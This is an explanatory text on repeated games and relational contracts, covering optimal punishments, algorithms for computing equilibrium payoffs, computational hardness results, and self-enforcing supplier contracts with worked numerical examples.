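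These punishment paths make up a penal code. Whenever one player alone deviates, from the intended path or from any punishment path, everyone moves to the start of that player's punishment path. A player who deviates from their own punishment therefore restarts it. The penal code is optimal if each player's punishment path gives them their lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such a worst equilibrium exists for each player when players discount the future.

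The argument is short. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever happens after a deviation is itself an equilibrium, so it gives the deviator at least the payoff from that player's worst equilibrium. Replace it with the worst equilibrium, and deviating becomes less attractive or stays as it was. The intended path therefore remains an equilibrium path. To test a path, it is enough to check that in every period, for every player,

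v ≥ (1−δ)d + δw,

where v is the player's average payoff from keeping to the path from now on, d is the most the player could get this period by deviating, and w is the payoff from the player's worst equilibrium.

The same inequality shows why restarting the punishment is a sufficient threat. In the first period of a player's own punishment, v equals w, so the condition reduces to w ≥ d: the whole punishment must be worth at least as much to the player as what they could get by deviating in its first period. In the game with H, this is the condition found above, 4δ − 1 ≥ 0.

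Abreu had already found the pattern of a short, severe spell followed by a return to cooperation in a study of firms that restrict output to keep prices high, *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986). In that paper the harshest symmetric punishments take this "stick-and-carrot" form. Ray works through a simplified case from Abreu's 1988 paper, in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. Both get 10 if both choose low, but a firm that switches to medium gets 15 for one period. Medium output by both, worth 7 to each, is an equilibrium of the stage game. If both choose high they flood the market and get −15 each. The min-max payoff is 0. The firms can sustain low output with any of four punishments, and the discount factor they need depends on which they use:

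| Punishment after a deviation | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| Both choose medium for ever | 5/8 (0.625) |
| Both choose high once, then low | 3/5 (0.6) |
| The deviator chooses medium against high once, then low against medium for ever | 4/7 (0.571) |
| The deviator chooses low against high for ever | 8/15 (0.533) |

The punishment in the last row is credible and holds the deviator to the min-max payoff forever. The firm with the high output gets 7 per period while it punishes. It could get 15 for one period by cutting its output to medium, but it would then become the target and get 0 in every later period. It therefore keeps punishing if 7 ≥ 15(1−δ), which gives the threshold of 8/15 for δ. Min-max strategies can form an equilibrium if the punisher earns enough while punishing, but they cannot in the game with H, where punishing costs the punisher 1 per period.

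Abreu's theorem shows how to use the worst equilibria but doesn't provide a way to find them. Kärki (2015), in *Computing pure-strategy punishments in repeated games*, notes that the min-max payoff and the equilibria of the stage game only give bounds on the payoffs in those worst equilibria.

Punishments that form an equilibrium can be easier to find when the parties can pay each other, because a punishment can then include a fine paid to the other party, who has no reason to refuse it. *Relational Communication* (2019) studies a long relationship in which one party sends messages, the other makes decisions and they can pay each other. In its model, the harshest equilibrium punishment for either party lasts one period, after which both return to the best equilibrium.

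### When one party can respond within the period

Abreu's proof relies on all players moving at once, so that the others can respond to a deviation only in the next period, when the players face the whole repeated game afresh. In most relational contracts, one party moves before the other, and the second can respond within the same period. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, showed that one punishment for each player may then not be enough. Play in later periods may have to depend on what the deviator did as well as on who deviated.

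One of their examples is a relationship in which both sides must invest before they can trade. The investment costs each side 2 per period, and together they produce something worth 10. Once both have invested, the buyer offers the supplier a price. If the supplier accepts, the buyer keeps the rest of the 10. If the supplier refuses, both lose what they invested. If there were only one period, the supplier would accept any positive price, so the buyer would offer almost nothing. Expecting this, the supplier would not invest.

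Let δ be 0.5, and suppose the two want to trade at a price of 6 in every period. After investing, the buyer gets 10 − 6 = 4 now and 2 in each later period, for a total present value of 6. The plan has to stop the buyer from offering less, and it can do so in two ways.

The supplier could accept the low price and never invest again. The buyer would then get 10 minus the price it offered, and nothing afterwards. This deters offers between 4 and 6, which would give the buyer at most 6, but not an offer close to zero, which would give it nearly 10.

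Alternatively, the supplier could refuse the low price, and both sides could invest again in the next period and trade at 6. The buyer would get nothing now and 2 in each later period, a total worth 2 today, so this would deter any low offer. But the supplier must be willing to refuse. Refusing brings it 6 − 2 = 4 in each later period, worth 4 today, so it will turn down any offer below 4 but not an offer of 5.

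The supplier needs both responses, because neither works for every offer. If the buyer offers at least 4 but less than 6, the supplier accepts and the relationship ends. If the buyer offers less than 4, the supplier refuses and they trade as before from the next period on. So a slightly low offer ends the relationship but a very low one does not, which is the opposite of what one might have expected, as Mailath and colleagues observe.

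If every low offer led to the same future, the supplier could get a price of at most 4. Suppose first that every low offer ended the relationship. The supplier would then accept any positive price, and the buyer would pay the agreed price x only if (10 − x) + (8 − x) ≥ 10, so x could be at most 4. If every low offer instead led to a refusal and a fresh start, the supplier would have to turn down offers just below x for future gains of x − 2, which are worth less. Both sides would still invest at a price of 4, so in this example the more elaborate punishment affects how they can divide the gains but not whether they trade.

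It can also determine whether cooperation is possible at all. In another example, one player can either behave well, leaving 20 per period for two others to share, or offer them bribes totalling 10. The bribes fail only if both refuse. If the two always share the 20 equally after refusing, a player offered the whole 10 turns it down only if 10(1−δ) ≤ 10δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. If the one who refused the larger bribe gets a larger share afterwards, a δ of 1/3 is enough.

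In the investment example, the difficulty disappears if the players are patient enough (δ ≥ 4/7). The supplier can then get a price of 8, which leaves the buyer with no gain. The only rule needed is that the supplier refuses every lower offer and they then carry on as before. Mailath and colleagues argue that economists have overlooked the order of moves within a period partly because folk theorems concern very patient players, for whom the order matters little.

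In all their examples, the party that responds within the period has to give something up, such as a price it would rather accept, so it needs a reward later. The buyer in the four-step supply game can also respond within the period, because it sees poor work before deciding on the bonus. But withholding the bonus saves the buyer money, so it needs no reward, and the plan can prescribe the same separation after every breach.

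## Judging when the search for the best equilibrium becomes intractable

A modeller can use Abreu's inequality to test one plan at a time. Finding the best plan is harder, because the modeller has to compare all the plans the parties could follow and work out how harsh a credible punishment can be. In some games, economists call this problem intractable.

"Intractable" has two senses. It can mean that there is no usable formula for the best equilibrium, although a laptop may still find it in a second for a small game with particular numbers. Computer scientists mean that there is no fast algorithm, because the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the game that large games can't be solved in practice.

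Thomas and Worrall (2010) found no formula for the optimal contract in *Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints*, where two partners invest in every period, divide what they produce and cannot borrow. The standard approach is to write the most that one partner can get as a function of what the contract promises the other, and then use the function's slope to find the best contract. Here the function may have kinks, where it has no slope, and the set of possible contracts may be non-convex, so a point with the right slope need not be the best one. Thomas and Worrall instead took a supposedly optimal contract, changed it slightly and checked whether the change would improve it. This showed that the contract settles down after finitely many periods, and that from then on the partners either both invest efficiently or both invest too little.

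### Guessing a set of payoffs and shrinking it

A modeller without a formula can compute. The standard method comes from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), who developed it for games in which players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. It also works when they see everything. Strategies are unwieldy because they cover infinitely many histories, so the method searches for payoffs instead. To check whether players will take certain actions today, the modeller only needs to know the continuation payoffs that would follow each outcome:

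1. Guess a set of payoffs large enough to contain every equilibrium payoff.
2. For each combination of actions today, find the continuation payoffs in the set that would make every player willing to take those actions.
3. Work out the total payoffs that result, and keep only these.
4. Repeat with the new, smaller set until it stops shrinking.

The iteration never removes an equilibrium payoff. In any equilibrium, what follows today's actions is itself an equilibrium, so its payoffs are still in the set and support today's actions. Conversely, every payoff in the final set belongs to an equilibrium. Some actions today and some continuation payoffs in the set support it, and each of those continuation payoffs is supported in the same way, without end. Together, these actions form a complete plan that passes the one-shot deviation check in every period.

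The original prisoner's dilemma, without the action H, is small enough to solve by hand. Let δ be 0.5, and measure continuation payoffs as per-period averages. Suppose that both players see the same coin toss before each period and can use it to choose between two plans, but do not otherwise randomise.

The initial guess is the set of all pairs of average payoffs that the stage game allows. On a graph, this set has corners at (3, 3) for mutual cooperation, (1, 1) for mutual defection, and (4, 0) and (0, 4) for one player defecting alone. The lowest payoff for either player is 0, so 0 is provisionally the harshest threat.

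Cooperating lowers a player's payoff today by 1, whatever the other does. At δ = 0.5, today and the future have equal weight in the average, so a player who cooperates needs a continuation payoff at least 1 above the threat. A player who defects is already playing a best reply and needs no reward. The table shows the corners of the area that each pair of actions supports, with the buyer's payoff first.

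| Today's actions | Continuation payoff needed | Average payoffs supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | At least 1 for both | (2, 2), (2, 3.33), (3, 3), (3.33, 2) |
| Only the buyer cooperates | At least 1 for the buyer | (0.5, 2.5), (0.5, 3.83), (1.5, 3.5), (2, 2) |
| Only the supplier cooperates | At least 1 for the supplier | (2.5, 0.5), (3.83, 0.5), (3.5, 1.5), (2, 2) |
| Both defect | Any in the set | (0.5, 2.5), (1, 1), (2.5, 0.5), (2, 2) |

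With the mixtures that the coin toss allows, these areas fill the original shape except for its two tips, where one player gets less than 0.5. The harshest threat therefore rises from 0 to 0.5. In the next round a player who cooperates needs at least 1.5, and pairs that give either player less than 0.75 are removed. In later rounds the cutoff rises to 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, approaching the min-max payoff of 1. The pair (3, 3) stays in the set every round, because cooperation today followed by (3, 3) gives (3, 3) again, and 3 is always more than a cooperating player needs.

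At δ = 0.2 the same procedure rules out cooperation. Today now counts four times as much as the future, so a player who cooperates needs a continuation payoff 4 above the threat. No pair in the initial set gives 4 to both players, so mutual cooperation is eliminated in the first round. Cooperation by one player survives that round, supported by a continuation payoff of exactly 4. The threat then rises to 0.8, so the player would need 4.8. Only mutual defection remains, and the set shrinks to the single pair (1, 1).

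### Making each round cheaper

At δ = 0.5 the cuts approach 1 but never reach it. After ten rounds the set still contains payoffs as low as 0.999, which no equilibrium gives. This error is harmless, but in larger games it is hard to tell how much of the remaining set equilibria can actually give. The set can also gain more and more corners, which makes each round slower than the last.

Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003) dealt with both problems. They fixed a list of directions in advance and used linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find how far the set extends in each. This keeps the description of the set the same size in every round. They also built a second set from the inside, containing only payoffs that some equilibrium gives, so the gap between the two sets measures the error.

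Abreu and Sannikov (2014) found that few corners need checking in two-player games. Consider an extreme point of the set and the actions that produce it. If both players strictly prefer not to deviate, the modeller can push the continuation payoffs further in the same direction, and ends up with the payoffs from repeating those actions forever. Otherwise at least one player is indifferent about deviating, which fixes that player's continuation payoff and puts the two players' continuation payoffs on a vertical or horizontal line. Such a line crosses the edge of a convex set at most twice. With one line for each player, a pair of actions therefore contributes at most four candidates, however many corners the previous set had.

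Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020) extended this work to games whose circumstances change over time. When no player is tempted to deviate, their algorithms calculate the long-run value of a plan in one step instead of adding it up period by period. They also showed that with three or more players, the set of equilibrium payoffs can have infinitely many corners.

These algorithms assume that the players share a random signal such as the coin toss, which Kärki notes simplifies the computation. Without one, the set of equilibrium payoffs may have gaps, and its worst points are hard to find. Kärki's algorithm searches for each player's worst equilibrium without any randomising. It extends possible punishment paths one period at a time and abandons a path once bounds on its payoff rule out a harsher punishment than the harshest found so far. It handles any number of players, even with different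 discount factors, but Kärki could not give a good theoretical limit on its running time.

### How hard it is to find any equilibrium

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possibility usually fails this test. In a one-shot game with two players, if we know which actions each player uses with positive probability in an equilibrium, linear programming can find the probabilities. But if each player has n actions, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² combinations of these sets of actions to try, which is about a million for ten actions and about a billion billion for 30.

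Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so the difficulty is finding one. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a finite path that never branches or loops must have another end. The path may be far too long to follow step by step, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for all such problems. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) notes that finding an equilibrium of a one-shot, two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

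Repetition makes an equilibrium easier to find when there are two players. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the reasoning behind the folk theorem. The algorithm computes each player's min-max payoff by linear programming, then looks for a pattern of outcomes that gives both players more and backs it with threats. This result needs no unproved assumption. However, it applies to players who care only about their long-run average payoff, so it does not settle what players with a discount factor of, say, 0.6 can sustain. The threats also need not be credible, because the algorithm only guarantees a Nash equilibrium.

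With three or more players the advantage disappears. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with k + 1 players is as hard as finding one of a one-shot game with k players. They show how to add a third player to any two-player game so that repetition creates no useful threats and the equilibria of the repeated game correspond to those of the original. The result applies to infinitely repeated games with discounting, provided the discount factor is not too close to 1 for the size of the game. It also applies to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Borgs and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, solves every problem in PPAD.

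Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its significance. They argue that if equilibria matter because real players have to find them, then those players also have limited computing power, and an equilibrium only needs to deter deviations that such players could work out, whereas the theorem allows any deviation. They also let players remember a few earlier coin tosses. With these changes, and assuming that secure public-key encryption exists, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players.

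In Halpern and colleagues' equilibrium, two players exchange an encrypted random number through their moves in the game and use it to secretly coordinate their punishment of the third. Suppose the target chooses A or B and gets 0 if both punishers choose the other letter, but 1 otherwise. If the punishers toss separate coins, they both pick the letter the target didn't choose only a quarter of the time, so the target averages 3/4. If they share one secret coin toss, they always pick the same letter and hold the target to an average of 1/2. Linear programming can find the best shared punishment quickly, but the problem is harder when the punishers randomise separately.

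Permanent punishment of this kind may be an empty threat, so they also construct a version in which the players are willing to punish. This version limits the length of each punishment and changes the encryption keys regularly, so that a player who happened to hold the secret could not exploit it for long.

The theorem of Borgs and colleagues applies to games with more than two players, so it does not cover an ordinary buyer and supplier. It covers an employer with several workers, but it shows only that some games are hard, and that the difficulty grows with the number of actions. A model with three parties and three actions each has 27 combinations of actions per period, and the theorem does not rule out solving it.

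### How hard it is to find the best one

Economists usually want to find the best equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) showed that for a one-shot game with two players, it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives a player at least a stated payoff. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would make it possible to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so P would equal NP. No such algorithm exists if P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Gilboa and Zemel also found that if a mediator can privately recommend an action to each player, linear programming can find the best equilibrium efficiently.

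Patience also makes the search easier. For two players who care only about long-run averages, the folk theorem reduces the search to a linear programme that finds the mixture of outcomes with the highest total payoff, subject to each player getting at least their min-max payoff. When players are very impatient, the future barely affects their choices, so the repeated game is about as hard as the one-shot game.

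A near-best equilibrium that is only approximately stable might be good enough, and for one-shot games there is a moderately fast way to find one. Every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses few actions, so a computer only has to search combinations of a few actions. With n actions, the running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. For 1,000 actions, n³ is a billion steps, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

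Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015) argued that no algorithm could do much better. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving at most three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, though perhaps more slowly than 2ⁿ. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, applied the same hypothesis to related problems, such as finding the approximate equilibrium best for one player.

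The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it in October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The new algorithms replace the n in the exponent with a term of order n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. This makes no practical difference. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions.

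The result on near-best equilibria needs an assumption to replace ETH, and an older hypothesis can serve. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. Under SH, no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.9, and the new algorithms do not do this. Braverman and his co-authors proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for near-best equilibria would solve 3-SAT with an exponent of about n^0.5. That would contradict SH, so their conclusion still holds if SH is true.

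Some of the evidence does not depend on ETH. Hazan and Krauthgamer had earlier shown that finding a near-best approximate equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, a problem with no known fast algorithm. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, assumed a separate hypothesis, "ETH for PPAD", which concerns the path-following problems described above. Under that hypothesis, he showed that even finding an arbitrary approximate equilibrium takes time of about n to the power log n if the accuracy required is high enough. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses the same hypothesis to extend the bound to much less accurate equilibria in games with a fixed number of players. The results of Gilboa and Zemel and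 of Borgs and colleagues do not use ETH either.

### When the parties keep different records

Models of relational contracts tend to become intractable because of what the parties know or because their circumstances change. The number of actions is rarely the obstacle, since most of these models use small games.

The method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti requires the parties to share a record of the past. After any such record, the rest of the plan is an equilibrium of the same game they faced at the start, so the set of equilibrium payoffs is the same in every period.

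Suppose instead that the buyer inspects each delivery privately and records "good" or "bad", while the supplier privately records whether the buyer seemed satisfied. After ten periods, each has one of 1,024 possible records and does not know which one the other has. To decide what to do, the supplier must use its own record to estimate the probability of each of the buyer's 1,024 possible records, and the buyer must do the same for the supplier's. The parties had the same information when the relationship began, but they start the eleventh period with different information. The rest of the plan is therefore no longer an equilibrium of the original game, and the modeller cannot use one set of payoffs for every period.

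### When today's actions change tomorrow's game

Kranz (2013) warns in *Relational Contracting, Repeated Negotiations, and Hold-Up* that the search for the best equilibrium can quickly become intractable in a stochastic game, where the stage game depends on a state that the players' actions can change. Economists use these games to model actions with lasting effects, such as building a factory for one customer or training a worker. The modeller needs a separate set of payoffs for each state, and has to check each pair of actions against the sets for all the states it could lead to. The worst punishment may also differ from state to state.

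The search is much easier when the players can voluntarily pay each other. In an accompanying paper, Kranz showed that a simple kind of equilibrium can then produce every payoff possible in equilibrium when plans depend only on the public record. In this simple kind, actions on the intended path depend only on the current state, and stick-and-carrot punishments deter deviations.

Suppose that in some state the buyer and supplier can earn an average total of 6 per period, and that each gets 1 in its own worst equilibrium. Without payments, the modeller must find out which divisions of the 6 the parties can produce through their future actions. With payments, the parties can choose the actions that yield 6 and then reach any division from (1, 5) to (5, 1) by paying a lump sum at the start. The party that owes the money pays, because refusing would bring it only 1. The modeller therefore needs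 only three numbers per state, the highest total and each party's lowest payoff. For ten states, that means 30 numbers instead of ten sets of payoffs that could have any shape.

The parties must be able to afford these payments. If their actions give each of them 3 per period, changing the division from (3, 3) to (1, 5) requires a lump sum of 2/(1−δ), which is 20 at δ = 0.9. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the partners cannot borrow, so they may have to divide the gains gradually. One partner may begin with no income and invest more than is efficient, in return for a larger share later.

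Kranz also gives a reason to be cautious about the best equilibrium when the model includes investment. In one of his examples, a seller can spend 70 on an investment that creates a gain of 100 from trading with a buyer. If the two always bargain afterwards and split the gain equally, the seller gets only 50 and does not invest, which is the hold-up problem. In the best equilibrium, the seller gets at least 70 after investing and nothing otherwise, so the seller invests. This result assumes that the parties will not reopen the bargain after the seller has spent the 70.

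### A stock of knowledge

Some models with changing states have a simple solution without this general result. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) studies a firm that wants an expert to train a novice. The state is the novice's knowledge, s, which starts at 0, can rise to 1 and never falls. In each period the firm pays the expert, who then chooses how much to teach, and the firm sees the result only in the next period. A more knowledgeable novice earns the firm more but takes work away from the expert.

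Teaching and payment have to proceed in steps, because the firm would have no reason to pay once it had learned everything, and the expert would have no reason to teach once fully paid. The modeller has to find the best sequence of steps out of infinitely many.

Kuang and colleagues prove that, whatever the novice already knows, the worst equilibrium for both the firm and the expert is for all payment and teaching to stop permanently. The modeller therefore does not have to search for punishments, and can write one condition for the firm and one for the expert in each period. In the contract that is best for the firm, the expert's condition holds with equality in every period, and the firm's does from the second period on.

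Write w(s) for the expert's income per period and π(s) for the firm's, both before any payment between them. The expert's condition means that each payment exactly covers the present value of the income that the expert lost through the previous period's teaching:

pₜ = [w(sₜ₋₁) − w(sₜ)]/(1−δ).

The firm's condition means that it pays exactly what the next piece of teaching is worth to it:

pₜ = δ[π(sₜ₊₁) − π(sₜ)]/(1−δ).

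Setting the two equal gives

δ[π(sₜ₊₁) − π(sₜ)] = w(sₜ₋₁) − w(sₜ),

which determines each step from the one before.

For example, suppose that complete knowledge would raise the firm's income by 2.5 per period and lower the expert's by 1, and that partial knowledge has proportional effects. At δ = 0.8, the left side is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 times the new teaching and the right side is 1 times the previous teaching, so each step is half as large as the last. The firm wants the largest possible first step, which is 0.5 because the later steps of 0.25, 0.125 and so on bring the total to exactly 1. The expert is paid nothing when teaching the first half, then gets 2.5 in the next period, 1.25 in the period after that, and so on.

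If the novice's knowledge were worth only 1.2 to the firm, each step would have to be slightly larger than the one before. The steps would soon exceed the limit of 1, so no teaching would take place, even though teaching would still raise the joint income of the firm and the expert. When incomes are not proportional to knowledge, teaching may also begin but stop permanently before reaching 1.

Kuang and colleagues compare the model with the joint venture that General Motors and the Chinese carmaker SAIC set up in 1997. The local government supported GM with cheap land and tax breaks, and GM transferred technology to SAIC over many years. SAIC launched its own brand in 2006, but GM was still withholding some key technology in 2012. This fits the model's prediction of gradual transfer, but one case cannot establish that the incentives in the model made the transfer gradual.

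### A checklist for the modeller

1. Look for an obvious worst equilibrium, such as permanent separation or an end to all payment and teaching. If there is one in every state, prove that it is the worst and go straight to the conditions for the intended path.
2. Check whether the parties can pay each other as much as the plan requires. If they can, look for the highest total first and divide it afterwards.
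3. Make the plan depend only on what all parties have seen. If private records are essential to the question, expect to need a different method.
4. Keep a state variable only if today's actions change it and the change affects later payoffs or punishments.
5. If there is still no formula, compute the set of equilibrium payoffs from the outside and the inside, and report the gap.
6. Before citing a theorem as proof that the problem is intractable, compare its number of players, its treatment of discounting and its underlying assumption with the model, and check whether it concerns any equilibrium or the best one.

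## Solving the contract with the rule that leaving ends it

To use Abreu's inequality, the modeller needs each party's payoff in its worst equilibrium, which is hard to find in most repeated games. If either party can end the contract by leaving, that payoff is the party's outside option, which is already specified in the model, so the modeller doesn't have to search for punishments.

No credible punishment can be harsher than separation, because no equilibrium can give a party less than its outside option from the next period on. A party expecting less would leave at the end of the current period. Both parties leaving is itself an equilibrium, since once one has left, the other's decision changes nothing, and it gives each party exactly its outside option. In Levin's version, where leaving lasts only one period, refusing to trade in every period gives the same payoffs for the same reasons.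 Both versions assume that the parties leave after a breach, which is not obvious when both would gain by carrying on.

### An exit from the prisoner's dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the action H, which harms both players. Suppose that either player can now leave at the end of each period. If either leaves, both get e in every later period. Let e be between 1 and 3, so that leaving is better than mutual defection but worse than cooperation.

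A player who defects gets 4 now and e in every later period. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4(1−δ) + δe,

which gives

δ ≥ 1/(4−e).

The threshold is 1/2 at e = 2 and 2/3 at e = 2.5. As e approaches 3, the players must be almost perfectly patient.

H does not appear in the condition. A player who expected a long spell of H would leave and take 2 per period instead. One period of H followed by cooperation is worth 4δ − 1 on average, so at e = 2 the players would accept it only if δ were at least 3/4. This punishment would then be milder than separation, and the players could cooperate without it.

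When neither player could leave, H made cooperation possible at any δ of at least 1/4. When players can leave, that threshold rises to 1/2, because a player who cheats can escape the harshest punishment. More generally, Watson notes that better outside options usually make it harder to keep the parties to a relational contract honest.

### Adding the buyer's condition to the supplier's

In the supply game, the buyer and the supplier each have a condition of this kind. Write c for the cost of good work and b for the bonus. Let Gₛ be the supplier's gain from continuing, which is everything it expects from the next period on, less what it would get by leaving. Let G_b be the same for the buyer. The supplier works if

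b + δGₛ ≥ c,

and the buyer pays the bonus if

δG_b ≥ b.

If both conditions hold, so does their sum, in which the bonus cancels:

δ(Gₛ + G_b) ≥ c.

Future payments cancel too, because the supplier receives whatever the buyer pays. Only the joint gain from continuing is left, and it depends on the work the supplier will do, not on how much the buyer will pay.

The converse also holds. The supplier needs a bonus of at least c − δGₛ, and the buyer will pay at most δG_b. If the joint gain is large enough to meet the summed condition, the first amount is no larger than the second, so some bonus satisfies both parties. They can then adjust the base payment to keep the total payment, and therefore each party's future gain, unchanged.

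MacLeod and Malcomson proved in 1989 that suitable payments can make a plan for the supplier's work self-enforcing if and only if, in every period, the discounted joint gain from continuing covers the cost of that period's work, and each party always expects at least its outside option. The plan also passes the one-shot deviation check after a breach, because both parties then leave.

The buyer's future gain counts as much as the supplier's, although only the supplier has to work. As Malcomson explains, a buyer with a lot to lose can credibly promise a large bonus, which motivates the supplier.

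In the numerical example, good work costs 4 and the surplus is 4 per period, so the condition is

4δ/(1−δ) ≥ 4,

or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.4 the future surplus is worth only 2.67 today. The plan that failed at that discount factor with a total payment of 7 therefore fails with any other total too.

The theorem also applies when the work varies, because it compares the cost of today's work with the gains from tomorrow on. At δ = 0.6, the future surplus is worth 4 × 1.5 = 6 today. If the buyer offered a suitable bonus, the supplier would take on a single rush job that cost it up to 6, compared with 4 for an ordinary order.

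Malcomson also considers a buyer who checks only some deliveries. If the buyer checks half of them at random, a supplier who does poor work saves 4 for certain but gets caught only half the time. The future surplus must then be at least 4/0.5 = 8, which raises the threshold for δ from 1/2 to 2/3.

Severance pay does not help sustain the contract, because it shifts part of the gain from continuing from one party to the other without changing the total. MacLeod and Malcomson found in their original paper that bonds, money that a worker deposits on joining and loses on leaving, do not help either. The parties need a surplus from continuing together. If each could immediately replace the other on equally good terms, the joint gain would be zero and the supplier would do no work that cost it anything.

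### From bonus pay to a high fixed wage

The summed condition does not fix the division of the surplus. At δ = 0.6 the example more than meets the condition, and the total payment can be anything from 5 to 9. The supplier works only if the bonus is at least 4 − 1.5 × (total − 5), and the buyer pays it only if it is at most 1.5 × (9 − total).

| Total payment | Supplier's gain per period | Buyer's gain per period | Feasible bonus | Base payment |
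|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 1 to −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 1.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 6 to 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 8 to 6.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the top row, the supplier gains nothing from the relationship itself, so the bonus alone must cover the cost of good work. The parties could set the bonus at 5 and the base payment at zero, which amounts to a piece rate. With a larger bonus, the base payment is negative, meaning that the supplier pays the buyer for the chance to earn the bonus.

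In the bottom row, the buyer gains nothing from continuing, so it would pay no bonus. The supplier gets a fixed 9 per period, an efficiency wage. A fixed payment alone is enough once the total reaches about 7.67.

The choice of bonus narrows as the parties become less patient. At δ = 0.5, each total payment allows only one bonus, equal to 9 minus the total.

### The best quality the parties can sustain

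So far the supplier has chosen between good work and poor work. Suppose instead that it can choose any quality q, which is worth q to the buyer and costs the supplier c(q). The outside options still add up to 2. The condition becomes

[δ/(1−δ)] × [q − c(q) − 2] ≥ c(q).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and collecting the cost terms gives

δ(q − 2) ≥ c(q).

Let c(q) = q²/25, so that a quality of 10 costs 4, as before. If a court could enforce quality, the parties would choose 12.5, where q − c(q) is largest. They have no reason to go above it, since that would lower their joint earnings and make the supplier's task more costly. If they are below it and the condition has slack, they should raise quality. A higher quality also increases the joint gain that supports the work of earlier periods. In the best contract, then, either quality is efficient or the condition holds with equality:

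δ(q − 2) = q²/25.

The larger solution of this equation is the highest quality they can sustain.

| δ | Best sustainable quality | Surplus per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0 |
| 0.32 | 4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 7.24 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 12.5 | 4.25 |

At δ = 0.4 the parties cannot sustain a quality of 10, but they can sustain 7.24 and keep most of the surplus. They reach the efficient quality when δ is about 0.595. As δ falls, the best sustainable quality declines until it reaches 4 at δ = 0.32, and below that the parties do not trade.

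The 2023 retrospective by MacLeod and Malcomson gives a different formula for the highest sustainable quality, as the q that maximises δq − c(q). This does not follow from their condition, because it finds the quality at which the condition has the most slack, which is the easiest to sustain rather than the highest. The formula gives 6.25 at δ = 0.5, where the parties can sustain 10, and 3.75 at δ = 0.3, where they can sustain nothing.

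### When good work sometimes fails

MacLeod and Malcomson's model excludes bad luck. Suppose careful work still costs the supplier 4 but produces a good component, worth 10, only nine times out of ten. Careless work costs nothing and produces a good component one time in ten. The buyer sees the component but not how the supplier made it. With careful work, the parties together earn an average of 9 − 4 = 5 per period, a surplus of 3.

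If they parted after every bad component, they would lose this surplus one time in ten, even though nobody had cheated. They do better to let the payment depend on the component and part only if someone refuses to pay. A bad component is then not a breach, because the contract provides for it. Levin worked out what such contracts can achieve, and three theorems in that 2003 paper serve the same purpose when results are uncertain as the summed condition does when they are certain.

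By Theorem 1, if some self-enforcing contract produces a given surplus, other self-enforcing contracts produce the same surplus and divide it in any way that leaves each party at least its outside option. The proof changes only the base payment in the first period. Once made, that payment doesn't affect any later choice, so every incentive stays the same.

In the original example at δ = 0.6, suppose the base payment is 5 and the bonus is 2, so that each party gains 2 per period. The buyer's gains over the whole relationship are worth 2/(1−δ) = 5 today. If the first base payment rises from 5 to 10 and nothing else changes, the supplier gets the entire surplus. The buyer still accepts, because it does no worse than it would elsewhere. This result assumes that the buyer can pay the extra 5 and that a unit of money is worth the same to both parties.

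According to Theorem 2, the parties lose nothing by using a stationary contract, with the same rule for work and pay in every period. A bonus now can replace a promise of promotion or better terms later. Suppose the buyer promises to raise the supplier's pay by 2 per period from the next period on. At δ = 0.6 that promise is worth 3 today, so a bonus of 3 today motivates the supplier just as well and costs the buyer the same. The buyer is also no more tempted to break its promise. It must pay 3 at once, but continuing the relationship is then worth 3 more to it, because its future payments are lower.

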